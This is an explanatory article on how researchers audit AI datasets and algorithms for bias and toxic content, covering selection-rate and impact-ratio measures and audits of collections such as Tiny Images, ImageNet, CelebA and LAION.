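# Auditing Datasets and Algorithms for Bias and Toxic Content

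## What it means to audit a dataset or an algorithm

Companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants, recognise faces, rank search results, moderate posts and generate text or images. Most of these systems learn from large collections of examples, called datasets. AI systems can be biased, meaning they treat or portray groups of people in systematically different ways. They can also produce toxic content, such as abuse or sexually exploitative images, and their datasets may contain the same material. An audit is an attempt by someone other than the builders to find such problems and hold the builders to account. Academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and campaign groups all carry out audits, and their evidence varies considerably in kind and strength.

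### Audits, auditors and targets

In computing, people often call any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more strictly, as an independent assessment that compares an identified target with stated expectations for the sake of accountability.

An audit must be independent, meaning that the people who measure the system are operationally separate from the team that engineered it, even if both work for the same company. An engineer who checks the accuracy of their own model before release is doing ordinary evaluation. An audit must also target a specific, named dataset or algorithm, so an experiment on a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not count. Finally, an audit must bear on someone's judgement of a real system, which excludes a paper that only compares fairness measures in the abstract.

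An algorithm audit examines the behaviour, code or decisions of a model or deployed product. A dataset audit examines the data that developers use to train or test a system. Birhane and colleagues include both types among the 341 academic papers they collected from 2018 to 2022. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, used a narrower definition that included only empirical studies of algorithmic systems in public use and excluded studies of input data alone, which left 62 audits. The wider definition is more useful for studying toxic content because a dataset can itself do harm, for example by circulating abusive images, whether or not any model reproduces them.

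Most AI companies do not disclose their training data, so auditors examine open datasets and infer industry practice from them. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the open datasets resemble the undisclosed ones. Researchers have taken the same approach with software, auditing Proctorio, a commercial exam-monitoring product, by testing OpenCV, the open-source vision software it uses.

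An internal auditor has a contract with the organisation under audit, as an employee or as a hired firm, while an external auditor does not. These labels can be misleading because an outside firm hired by the organisation counts as internal. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility was an internal auditor when it examined Google's celebrity face recognition system on Google's behalf, and so are the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires for large platforms. Internal auditors typically test for compliance and try to limit the company's liability. External auditors choose their targets according to the concerns of the people they serve, but often struggle to get the information they need.

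### The four stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide the process into four stages, though not every audit includes all of them. The first is harms discovery, in which the auditor decides which organisation to examine, whom its system might harm and how. Complaints are one starting point. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although the couple had access to the same assets. Other customers reported similar cases, and New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, call episodes like this "organic" audits and note that they lack systematic sampling and experimental control. An auditor who starts from a complaint therefore still has to measure the harm.

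The next step is standards identification, in which the auditor names the expectation the system should meet. This can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Without a standard, the auditor cannot judge whether a measured result is bad.

Performance analysis is the measurement itself, and the choice of method depends heavily on what data and access the auditor can get. In the final stage, communication and advocacy, the auditor takes the result to the company, regulators or the public. This stage is part of the audit because the purpose of an audit is accountability, although Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the consequences the auditors want.

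Auditors can do this work before a system goes into use, during a restricted release, or after the public has widely adopted it. Before release, they have no real decisions to analyse, which limits what they can learn. If they wait until afterwards, the system may already have caused harm.

### From housing tests to algorithms

The method is older than computing. Vecchione and colleagues recount how American civic organisations worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. No civil rights statute yet allowed them to sue, so they needed facts to persuade people. In "community self-surveys", researchers trained residents to collect the data. The organisers thought people would trust findings they had gathered themselves and be more willing to act on them.

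In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests of the housing market, again with community groups. These tests showed discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy. In a paired test, two testers who differ in race but are otherwise as similar as possible approach the same landlord with equivalent stories, so that any difference in how the landlord treats them can be attributed to race.

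Researchers applied the same reasoning to jobs. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) cites a 2003 study in Milwaukee in which white applicants with a criminal record received callbacks at more than three times the rate of Black applicants with the same record. The white applicants with a record also received callbacks at a higher rate than Black applicants without one.

Live testers are expensive, and nobody can match two people perfectly. Social scientists therefore moved towards correspondence studies, which replace the testers with invented applications on paper or online. In the best-known one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each. Résumés with names common among white people were 50 percent more likely to bring a callback. (Put the other way round, the other résumés brought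 about a third fewer callbacks, and not "about 50%" fewer, as Vecchione and colleagues have it.)

The added control came with drawbacks. Most of these studies stop at the callback. In one analysis of more than 100 tests of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Many studies also send the two versions of an application to different employers and compare the totals. This design measures discrimination across a market but cannot identify the employers responsible, which critics of the method have called "villainy without villains". Community groups also lost most of their role in the work.

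Like earlier audits that used fictitious applicants, algorithm audits send chosen inputs to a decision maker and record the results. In place of the applicants, they can use sock puppets, which are programs that impersonate users. Algorithm auditors also usually examine one identifiable system, so they can name the system responsible for any problem they find.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision maker takes race or sex into account, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral procedure produces different outcomes for different groups. Paired tests detect disparate treatment by varying race or sex under experimental control. But many algorithms in areas such as hiring do not receive race or sex as an input, so the auditor has nothing obvious to vary. Most algorithm audits have therefore dropped the experimental control and compare outcomes across existing groups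 of people.

A critic of that approach can object that something else, such as qualifications, explains the difference. The results also depend on whose data the auditor used, and a system that looks even-handed on one population may not be so on another. Vecchione and colleagues criticise an audit of the hiring company HireVue because the consultancy that carried it out reported no bias in the assessment but gave no details of the data it had used. Paired tests also have a conceptual weakness. Race and gender shape a person's schooling, work history and much else, so a tester who changes only the name on a résumé leaves out a large part of what it is to be Black or a woman in a labour market.

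### From web pages to training data

Web-scale datasets are too large for anyone to read through. Their builders usually start from a crawl, in which a program follows links between web pages and saves a copy of each page. Many training datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. To make a text dataset, builders extract the text and then filter it, for instance by removing duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, or pages that contain words on a blocklist. To make an image dataset, they collect images that have alt-text, the written description that a web page attaches to an image, and use that text as the caption. The non-profit LAION built two widely used datasets this way, LAION-400M (about 400 million image-caption pairs) and LAION-2B-en (about 2 billion). LAION filtered the pairs mainly with an AI model that scored how well each caption matched its image, and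 discarded those with low scores. A pair could therefore enter the dataset without any person judging whether the caption was accurate or decent.

Training turns these examples into a model. A language model receives some text and predicts the next word or part of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word more probable. Many image generators learn in a similar way to turn random noise into a picture that fits a caption. After a very large number of adjustments, the parameters reflect patterns in the data. These patterns can include the words and pictures that tend to appear alongside particular groups of people.

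### Opportunities, portrayals and toxic content

Bias can affect who gets opportunities. A résumé screener that passes fewer women than equally qualified men denies particular people interviews, and an auditor can count those interviews. Bias can also affect how people are portrayed. An image generator that draws sexualised pictures when a user asks for women of one nationality demeans everyone in that group, even though it denies no one a job or a loan. Measuring this harm requires someone to decide first what counts as demeaning, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases. The same system can cause both kinds of harm, and Bandy singles out advertising algorithms as deserving more study for this reason.

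Toxic content is hateful, abusive, sexually exploitative or otherwise harmful text and images. Hate speech is a narrower category, content that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. A violent threat against a neighbour is toxic, but it is hate speech only if it attacks the neighbour for such a characteristic. The distinction affects counts because auditors of large datasets usually rely on a classifier, a model that assigns each item to a category. A hate speech classifier that works as intended will leave much toxic material unflagged, so its total is not comparable with the total from a general toxicity classifier.

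### Selection rates, impact ratios and error gaps

The usual measures of unequal allocation come from US employment law. The official questions and answers in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* set out the calculation, which takes two divisions:

- selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ applicants from that group
- impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

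Suppose a screening tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio for group B is its selection rate divided by group A's, or 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this tool should be examined further. The agencies behind the guidelines describe the rule as a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition of discrimination. An employer can still justify the procedure by showing that it measures what the job requires.

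A low ratio may also be an accident of small numbers. A common check is to divide the difference between the two selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. In the example, p is 0.51 and z is about 2.5. If the tool favoured neither group, chance would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred times. If the numbers were halved, to 30 of 50 and 21 of 50, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce such a difference about 7 times in a hundred, which is above the customary threshold of 5.

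In an example from the EEOC, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for rates of 20 and 15 percent and a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone. It would also be wrong to infer that the employer is fair, because with so few hires even a large real difference will often fail a test of significance. More data is needed, and the rule (EEOC, 2024) allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the selection procedure elsewhere.

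In an audit, it is safest to use the term "adverse impact" only when the impact ratio is both below 0.8 and statistically significant. The guidelines are more flexible. In one hypothetical case, a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. If those figures came from a nationwide sample, the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact. When a procedure passes nearly everyone, an auditor should also compare rejection rates.

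The guidelines compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but they do not require employers to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. An intersectional audit compares these combinations too. Suppose four groups are equal in size, and a tool passes 80 percent of white women and of Black men but only 20 percent of Black women and of white men. The pass rate is then 50 percent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so comparing by sex or race alone shows no difference.

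The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act itself protect workers against unfair barriers,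 including those that AI creates. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio whatever the outcome, but it is unclear whether a federal agency would act on it.

Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. For that, auditors use the error gap, the difference between two groups in how often a system is wrong about them:

- error gap = error rate for one group − error rate for the other

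Suppose that 50 applicants in each group of the screening tool example were qualified. In group A, the tool rejects 5 qualified applicants and accepts 15 unqualified ones. In group B, it rejects 15 qualified applicants and accepts 7 unqualified ones. It still selects 60 people from group A and 42 from group B. The tool makes 20 mistakes in group A and 22 in group B, an error gap of only 2 percentage points. But it rejects 10 percent of the qualified people in group A and 30 percent of those in group B, a gap of 20 points. An auditor who reports an error gap therefore has to say which errors they counted. The auditor also has to know the right answers, which is easy for a face recognition test with labelled photographs but very hard for hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

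### Kinds of evidence

Audits of bias and toxic content draw mainly on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Opens individual examples and describes them | That harmful items exist, and what they are like | Covers a small part of a large dataset |
| Measuring whole datasets | Runs a classifier or a word search over every item | Roughly how common a type of content is | Inherits the mistakes of the classifier or word list |
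| Testing with chosen inputs | Sends selected photographs, names or prompts to a system | How the system responds to a difference that the auditor controls | The inputs may not resemble real use |
| Records of real decisions | Compares outcomes or errors across groups | What happened to actual people | Other differences between the groups may explain the result |

Testing with chosen inputs needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs without seeing the model's internals or training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes several ways to collect evidence from online platforms with such access. Auditors can scrape pages automatically, though a small change in a site's layout may break their tool. They can query the platform's API, if it has one that returns the data they need. They can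 use sock puppets, which imitate users with a given profile, to see what those users would encounter, but the imitation is at best approximate. In a crowd-sourced audit, real users pass on what they see, often through a browser extension. In the cases the institute reviewed, these extensions worked only on desktop computers and so missed what people see on their phones.

Direct access to the code helps an auditor learn what objective a system is designed to optimize. But the institute points out that codebases can be huge, that individual engineers in large companies rarely understand how every part of a platform works, and that effects on users are hard to see in code.

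## Reading datasets by hand

The oldest way to audit a dataset is to look through it by hand. Auditors first decide where to look, usually by choosing categories that describe people or by typing words into a search tool. They go through the material they find, try to trace how each offensive label or caption got into the dataset, and document examples so that others can check them. When they publish, they usually blur the images and mask the slurs.

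### Slurs as labels

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built 80 Million Tiny Images to help develop object recognition systems. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman report in *80 million tiny images* that it contained 79,302,017 pictures, each 32 pixels square and loosely labelled with one of 75,062 English nouns. The nouns came from WordNet, a database that psychologists at Princeton began in the 1980s. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, where a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. The MIT team's software sent each noun to image search engines and saved the results under that noun.

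WordNet includes slurs, as many dictionaries do, and the MIT team did not screen them out. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) went through the labels and counted the pictures under some of the worst. Nine derogatory terms each had more than a thousand pictures, Biometric Update reported in *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*. The pictures under "whore" included a head shot of a woman, a mother holding her baby next to Santa Claus, a woman in a bikini and pornographic actresses, according to The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset*.

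A training dataset that uses a slur as a label attaches the word to photographs of real people, while a dictionary entry records how people use the word. A model trained on the dataset may learn to apply the slur to people who look similar. Birhane made much the same point to The Register. An auditor has to see the picture and the label together to notice the problem, because a photograph of a mother with her baby is harmless by itself.

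WordNet also supplied the categories for ImageNet, probably the most influential dataset in computer vision. The full version has about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. When the ImageNet team built it in 2009, they removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". But WordNet does not mark all its slurs, so some remained. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, asked 12 graduate students to reread the labels. They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 as unsafe, either because the word itself was offensive or because it could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, as with a religion or a sexual orientation. These categories held about 600,000 images. Of the remaining 1,239, only 158 described something visible; a photograph cannot show that someone is a philanthropist, for example.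 The research team included some of ImageNet's creators, so this was a self-review rather than a strict audit.

Labels also spread from one dataset to the next. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 flagged categories, including "bad person" and "orphan", in ML-Images, a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent.

### Photographs taken without consent

Prabhu and Birhane also looked for harmful pictures in the widely used 1,000-category version of ImageNet, which has more than 1.3 million images. They first used one software model to score each image for sexual content and others to estimate the age and sex of the people in it. The highest-scoring categories were bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and bras, and most of the people in them were young women. This left about 7,000 images, which five volunteers labelled by hand. All five agreed that 61 were pornographic, showed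 exposed private parts, or were voyeuristic pictures taken on beaches or up women's skirts.

Dividing 61 by 7,000 does not give ImageNet's rate of abusive images, because the auditors searched where they expected to find such images and the requirement of full agreement excluded borderline cases. They did establish that the dataset contained such images. They also used a face search engine to identify women in these images, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They alerted the curators but published no further details, for fear of drawing attention to the women.

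Context can also count in a picture's favour. One ImageNet picture showing exposed genitals turned out to be by the art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, though possessing a copy would still be a crime in some countries.

### A favourable label

A label can be biased without being a slur. CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs, marks each face as having or lacking each of 40 attributes, including "Attractive". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) audits this label. It combines hand labelling with statistics by analysing human annotators' existing judgements rather than reading the photographs one by one.

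Park and He sorted the other 39 attributes into seven clusters by how often they occur together, and assigned each photograph to the cluster it fitted best. One cluster combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling, and another combines grey hair, baldness, facial hair, a double chin and neckties. They then compared how often annotators had called the faces in each cluster attractive.

| Cluster | Faces marked female | Faces marked male |
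|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up and jewellery | 75% | 28% |
| Ageing, facial hair and neckties | 6% | 10% |

The odds of a woman being called attractive were about 98 percent lower in the second cluster than in the first, compared with 72 percent lower for men. This fits the familiar double standard in which people judge women more harshly than men for ageing. An auditor who compared only the totals might conclude that the label favours women, because annotators called women attractive more often than men overall.

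The comparison has a serious weakness, which Park and He acknowledge. Few women fall into a cluster defined partly by beards and baldness, and those who do may differ from the men in other ways. The result therefore does not show that annotators would judge a man and a woman of similar appearance differently. CelebA's documentation also gives little information about who the annotators were.

### Ordinary searches in LAION-400M

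LAION-400M has captions instead of a fixed list of categories, so an auditor cannot just read down the labels. LAION published a search page with the dataset, and users soon complained that harmless searches returned pornography. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested this in September 2021 by searching for words such as "big", "small", "Asian", "Nigerian", "Mummy", "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and "Latina". All of these returned images from pornographic websites. Some of the images they found showed rape, and others were faked pictures of female celebrities.

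They also searched for words that might bring out stereotypes. "CEO" returned men and no women, and "terrorist" returned Middle Eastern men but nobody in Ku Klux Klan robes, according to a summary of the audit, *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*.

The search page ranked images with CLIP, the OpenAI caption-matching model that LAION had also used as its filter. CLIP has known biases, so it might have ranked pornography near the top of the results even if it was only a small part of the dataset. To check, Birhane and colleagues downloaded the captions and web addresses for the whole dataset and searched them directly. They pulled out every caption that contained "desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "nun" or "Latina", then checked whether the caption or address also contained one of seven words, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot".

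| Word in caption | Matching pairs | Pairs that also contained a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% |

This largely answers the objection about the search page, because no ranking was involved. The percentages are less reliable. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and if the check matched parts of words, "photo" and "hotel" would have counted too. The check will also have missed some pornography that had none of the seven words in its caption or address.

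LAION had estimated that less than 1 percent of the dataset was unsuitable for viewing at work, which could still be true given these results. The three searches turned up about 25,000 suspect pairs out of 414 million, a tiny share of the dataset but a large share of the pairs associated with the word "Latina". LAION's warning tags were of little help, since only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" pairs carried the tag for sexual content.

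Birhane and colleagues traced the problem to how people write alt-text. Websites often write it to attract visitors from search engines, and pornographic sites do this with words like "mom", "nun" and "sister". The auditors also found innocent pictures of schoolgirls captioned with terms that sexual predators search for. A filter that checks only images would pass these pairs.

LAION's filter, which kept an image-caption pair if CLIP gave it a score of at least 0.3, did not reliably remove such captions. The auditors wrote two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The filter would have discarded the accurate one, which described her as an astronaut and scored 0.28, and kept the sexist one, which described her as a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" and scored 0.31.

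### A hundred lines per language

All of these auditors chose where to look. An auditor who draws lines at random can roughly estimate how common a problem is. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues did this for five large multilingual text datasets in *Quality at a Glance* (2021). Three pair sentences with translations, and the other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain text in one language at a time. Fifty-one volunteers, who together spoke about 70 languages, read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language collections. They marked each line as correct, badly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all, and flagged anything offensive or pornographic.

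| Dataset | Languages read | Lines read | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Pornographic, each language counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 8,037 | 29% | 54% | 5.3% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 2,214 | 76% | 83% | 0.6% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 1,997 | 24% | 51% | 0.0% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 3,517 | 87% | 99% | 0.5% |
| mC4 | 48 | 5,314 | 72% | 93% | 0.4% |

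In 87 of the 205 collections, fewer than half of the lines were correct, and in 15 none were. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana. In 11 of the languages in CCAligned, more than a tenth of the lines were pornographic. Other offensive content was rare in all five datasets.

The two columns for correct lines help explain why these failures had received so little attention. English makes up 36 percent of mC4, and the dataset's eight largest languages are almost free of errors, so anyone who samples it as a whole will mostly see good text. The errors affect speakers of less common languages. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that a dataset with a long list of languages can make the field look more inclusive than it is.

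The volunteers focused on the smallest collections and on languages they could read, so the averages do not describe each dataset as a whole. Only one person judged each line, and some did not speak the language and relied on dictionaries and web searches. On a subset of CCAligned, these non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time about whether a line was correct. One of OSCAR's creators was also an auditor, so that part of the work was not fully independent.

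Sample size matters most for toxic content. A random sample of 100 lines is enough to estimate the share of correct text to within about 10 percentage points. But if one line in a thousand is hateful, a sample of that size will contain no hateful lines about nine times out of ten. Random reading therefore works well for finding widespread failures but often misses rare ones. A targeted search can find rare material, but it can't be used to estimate how rare that material is.

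### The objection that examples are hand-picked

Critics can say that any dataset this large contains something awful and that auditors went looking for it. The Register noted that the offensive share of these datasets is small and easy to dismiss as anomalies.

Birhane and colleagues replied to this objection when they presented the astronaut captions. They argued that the important point was how easily they could produce such "corner cases", which they attributed to associations built into CLIP, and they published their code so that readers could try other examples. They also pointed out that small rates become large numbers at this scale. If 0.1 percent of a billion images showed sexual abuse, that would be a million images. (The 0.1 percent is hypothetical, not a measurement.)

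The reply is strongest where the auditors identified a cause. Software copied WordNet's nouns into Tiny Images without anyone screening them, so the slurs are a predictable result of the method, and any dataset built the same way is likely to have them. Some claims also don't depend on how common an image is, since a woman photographed up her skirt has been wronged even if the dataset contains only one such picture.

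The argument that these problems must be common because they are easy to find is weaker. Two altered captions cannot show how often CLIP scores a false description higher than a true one, and a list of searches that returned pornography means little without the number that did not. Auditors could largely fix this by choosing their search terms in advance and reporting every result, but they would still need to measure the whole dataset to learn how common the material is.

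Reading also cannot show that a dataset is clean. When MIT withdrew Tiny Images, it said the images were so small and numerous that even inspecting them by hand could not guarantee that every offensive one would be removed.

### The strain on people who look

Birhane and her co-authors reported that they and the colleagues who helped them go through LAION-400M experienced discomfort, nausea and headaches. They worked alone and away from their offices so that co-workers would not see the images. To choose and blur examples for publication, they had to look at the worst images again.

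Most of the research on this kind of harm concerns content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators in which 93 percent had moderate to severe mental distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. Moderators may view thousands of graphic images a day, far more than most auditors, so the figure does not apply directly to auditors. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that other studies have linked work with harmful content to burnout, changes in beliefs and post-traumatic stress disorder.

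Auditors who test a model by provoking it may face a further strain, because they have to play an abusive user. Pendse and colleagues describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, who do this work for AI companies. But red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that psychological research on red-teamers is still limited.

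*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limits on daily exposure, a clear right to opt out, mental health support and sharing difficult material across a team. Some of these safeguards conflict with good measurement, because a second or third reader makes a judgement more reliable but also means another person has to look at the picture.

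## Measuring hateful and skewed content across whole datasets

Auditors use software to estimate how common harmful content is in a whole dataset. They first decide what to count, such as captions, web pages or faces, and whether to process every item or a random sample. A classifier then gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to a category such as hate speech. The auditors choose a threshold and divide the number of items that score above it by the number processed. Finally, they check some of the results by hand.

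A large sample mostly solves the problem of rare content. If one caption in a thousand is hateful, a random sample of a million will contain about a thousand hateful captions, and chance will rarely change that figure by more than about 60. The hand check catches a different kind of error, the software's mistakes. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten datasets for contact details and checked 100 random matches of each kind. In LAION-2B-en, 94 percent of the apparent email addresses were genuine, but only 7 percent of the apparent phone numbers were, so most of the million or so phone numbers the software reported there were false matches.

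### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Some AI developers have argued that the size of a dataset can make up for its poor quality. The researchers who built ALIGN, a Google model that matches images with text, wrote that scale let them avoid much of the curating and labelling of data. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B-en to see whether hateful captions become more common as a dataset grows.

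LAION distributed the two datasets as 32 and 128 files. The auditors lacked the computing power to process everything, so they drew 100,000 captions from each file, which gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran these through pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit whose hate speech classifier learned to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three scores: one for hateful speech, one for whether the speech targets specific people, and one for aggression. From these scores they calculated a measure they call the Hate Content Rate:

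- Hate Content Rate (%) = 100 × captions that score above the threshold ÷ captions in the sample

Two captions from LAION-400M show how the formula works. A political headline about President Biden's spending and illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hateful, 0.02 for targeted and 0.45 for aggressive. A caption mentioning a slave and an "angry blond mistress" scored 0.97, 0.89 and 0.92 on the same three measures. Suppose a sample of 1,000 captions contains these two, a third that scores 0.60 for hateful only, and 997 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the hateful rate is 100 × 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percent, and the targeted rate is 0.1 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers the hateful rate to 0.1 percent.

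The captions also show how broad the measure is. Many people would call the first partisan but not hateful, and the second reads like the title of a pornographic video.

For their main comparison, Birhane and colleagues counted a caption if any of its three scores was above 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
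| 95% confidence interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |

The reported increase of nearly 12 percent is relative. The rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or 46 more captions in every 100,000, which is an increase of about 15 percent over the smaller dataset's rate. The 12 percent figure is lower because it comes from a deliberately cautious comparison between the bottom of the larger dataset's confidence interval and the top of the smaller one's. The larger dataset also had the higher rate at every other threshold and on each of the three scores.

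*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the size of LAION-2B-en as 2.32 billion pairs, so a rate of 0.344 percent is about 8 million captions. The equivalent count for LAION-400M is about 1.2 million.

The absolute rates depend heavily on pysentimiento. Birhane and colleagues looked at some of the captions but do not report how often pysentimiento classified them correctly, and they ask other researchers to repeat the count with different tools. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, because if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both, it will distort both rates in a similar way.

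It is less clear that size caused the increase, because the study compares only two datasets and they differ in more than size. LAION lowered the threshold of its caption-matching filter from 0.3 for the smaller dataset to 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues offer the lower threshold as one possible explanation. Another is that LAION drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded.

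Small datasets can also be worse than large ones. The BabyLM corpus has only 100 million words, and researchers use it to train models on an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39 percent of its sentences are toxic or hateful. The organisers of the BabyLM workshop acknowledge in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that the corpus is worse in this respect than the data used to train some larger models, and they have released a cleaned version. A dataset's sources and filters probably matter more than its size. Still, the LAION comparison shows that a bigger release may not be as clean as its predecessor. Applying even the upper estimate for LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en would have undercounted the flagged captions by more than 800,000.

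### Filtering by image alone

LAION scored each image in LAION-2B-en for how likely it was to be unsafe for viewing at work, and recommended that users discard images that scored 0.5 or more. The classifier that produced these scores uses only the image. Birhane and colleagues checked the captions with pysentimiento, which rated about 6.3 percent as probably hateful among the pairs the filter would discard and 0.24 percent among the pairs it would keep.

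Hateful text is therefore unusually common in the pairs the filter removes, but there are so few of these pairs that most of the hateful text stays. Given the overall rate of 0.344 percent, roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions would remain. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women and accompanied inoffensive pictures. Birhane and colleagues recommend that builders filter on both text and images. They also want builders to publish the raw scores, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories can set a stricter threshold than someone who needs stock photographs.

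### Web text and the choice of measure

Elazar and colleagues built tools to count and search text at a much larger scale, and applied them to ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes. A toxic language classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, and a list of toxic terms flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 percent.

The classifier and the word list can give very different results on the same data. In C4, a filtered extract of Common Crawl, the classifier flagged 5.75 percent of documents and the list flagged 0.01 percent, probably because the builders of C4 had already used a blocklist to remove pages with offensive words. A second word list finds almost nothing after that, even if much of the remaining text is abusive in more ordinary vocabulary. In LAION-2B-en, which had no such word filter, the two results were close, at 1.09 and 0.89 percent. Both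 figures are well above the Hate Content Rate for the same captions, as expected, since toxic content is the broader category.

Duplicate captions also complicate these rates. More than half of the captions in LAION-2B-en are exact copies of another caption, and "Front Cover" alone appears about a million times. Counting every copy measures what a model would be trained on if its developers used the data as published, but an auditor who wants to know how many different hateful captions exist should remove the copies first.

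A word list or a simple toxicity classifier may also confuse a page that promotes harm with one that discusses it, such as an article on suicide prevention. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to separate the two by writing detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and having it classify a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered dataset.

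| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| – Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| – Self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| – Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| – Misinformation and ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| – Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discusses a harmful subject without promoting it | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

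The two filtered datasets contain much less sexual material than Common Crawl but no less hate. FineWeb is almost as toxic overall as Common Crawl, largely because of self-harm content, which in this audit is mostly about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. The samples are separate, so the comparison is not a true before-and-after test of filtering, but it suggests that word-based filters handle pornography better than harms that have no distinctive vocabulary.

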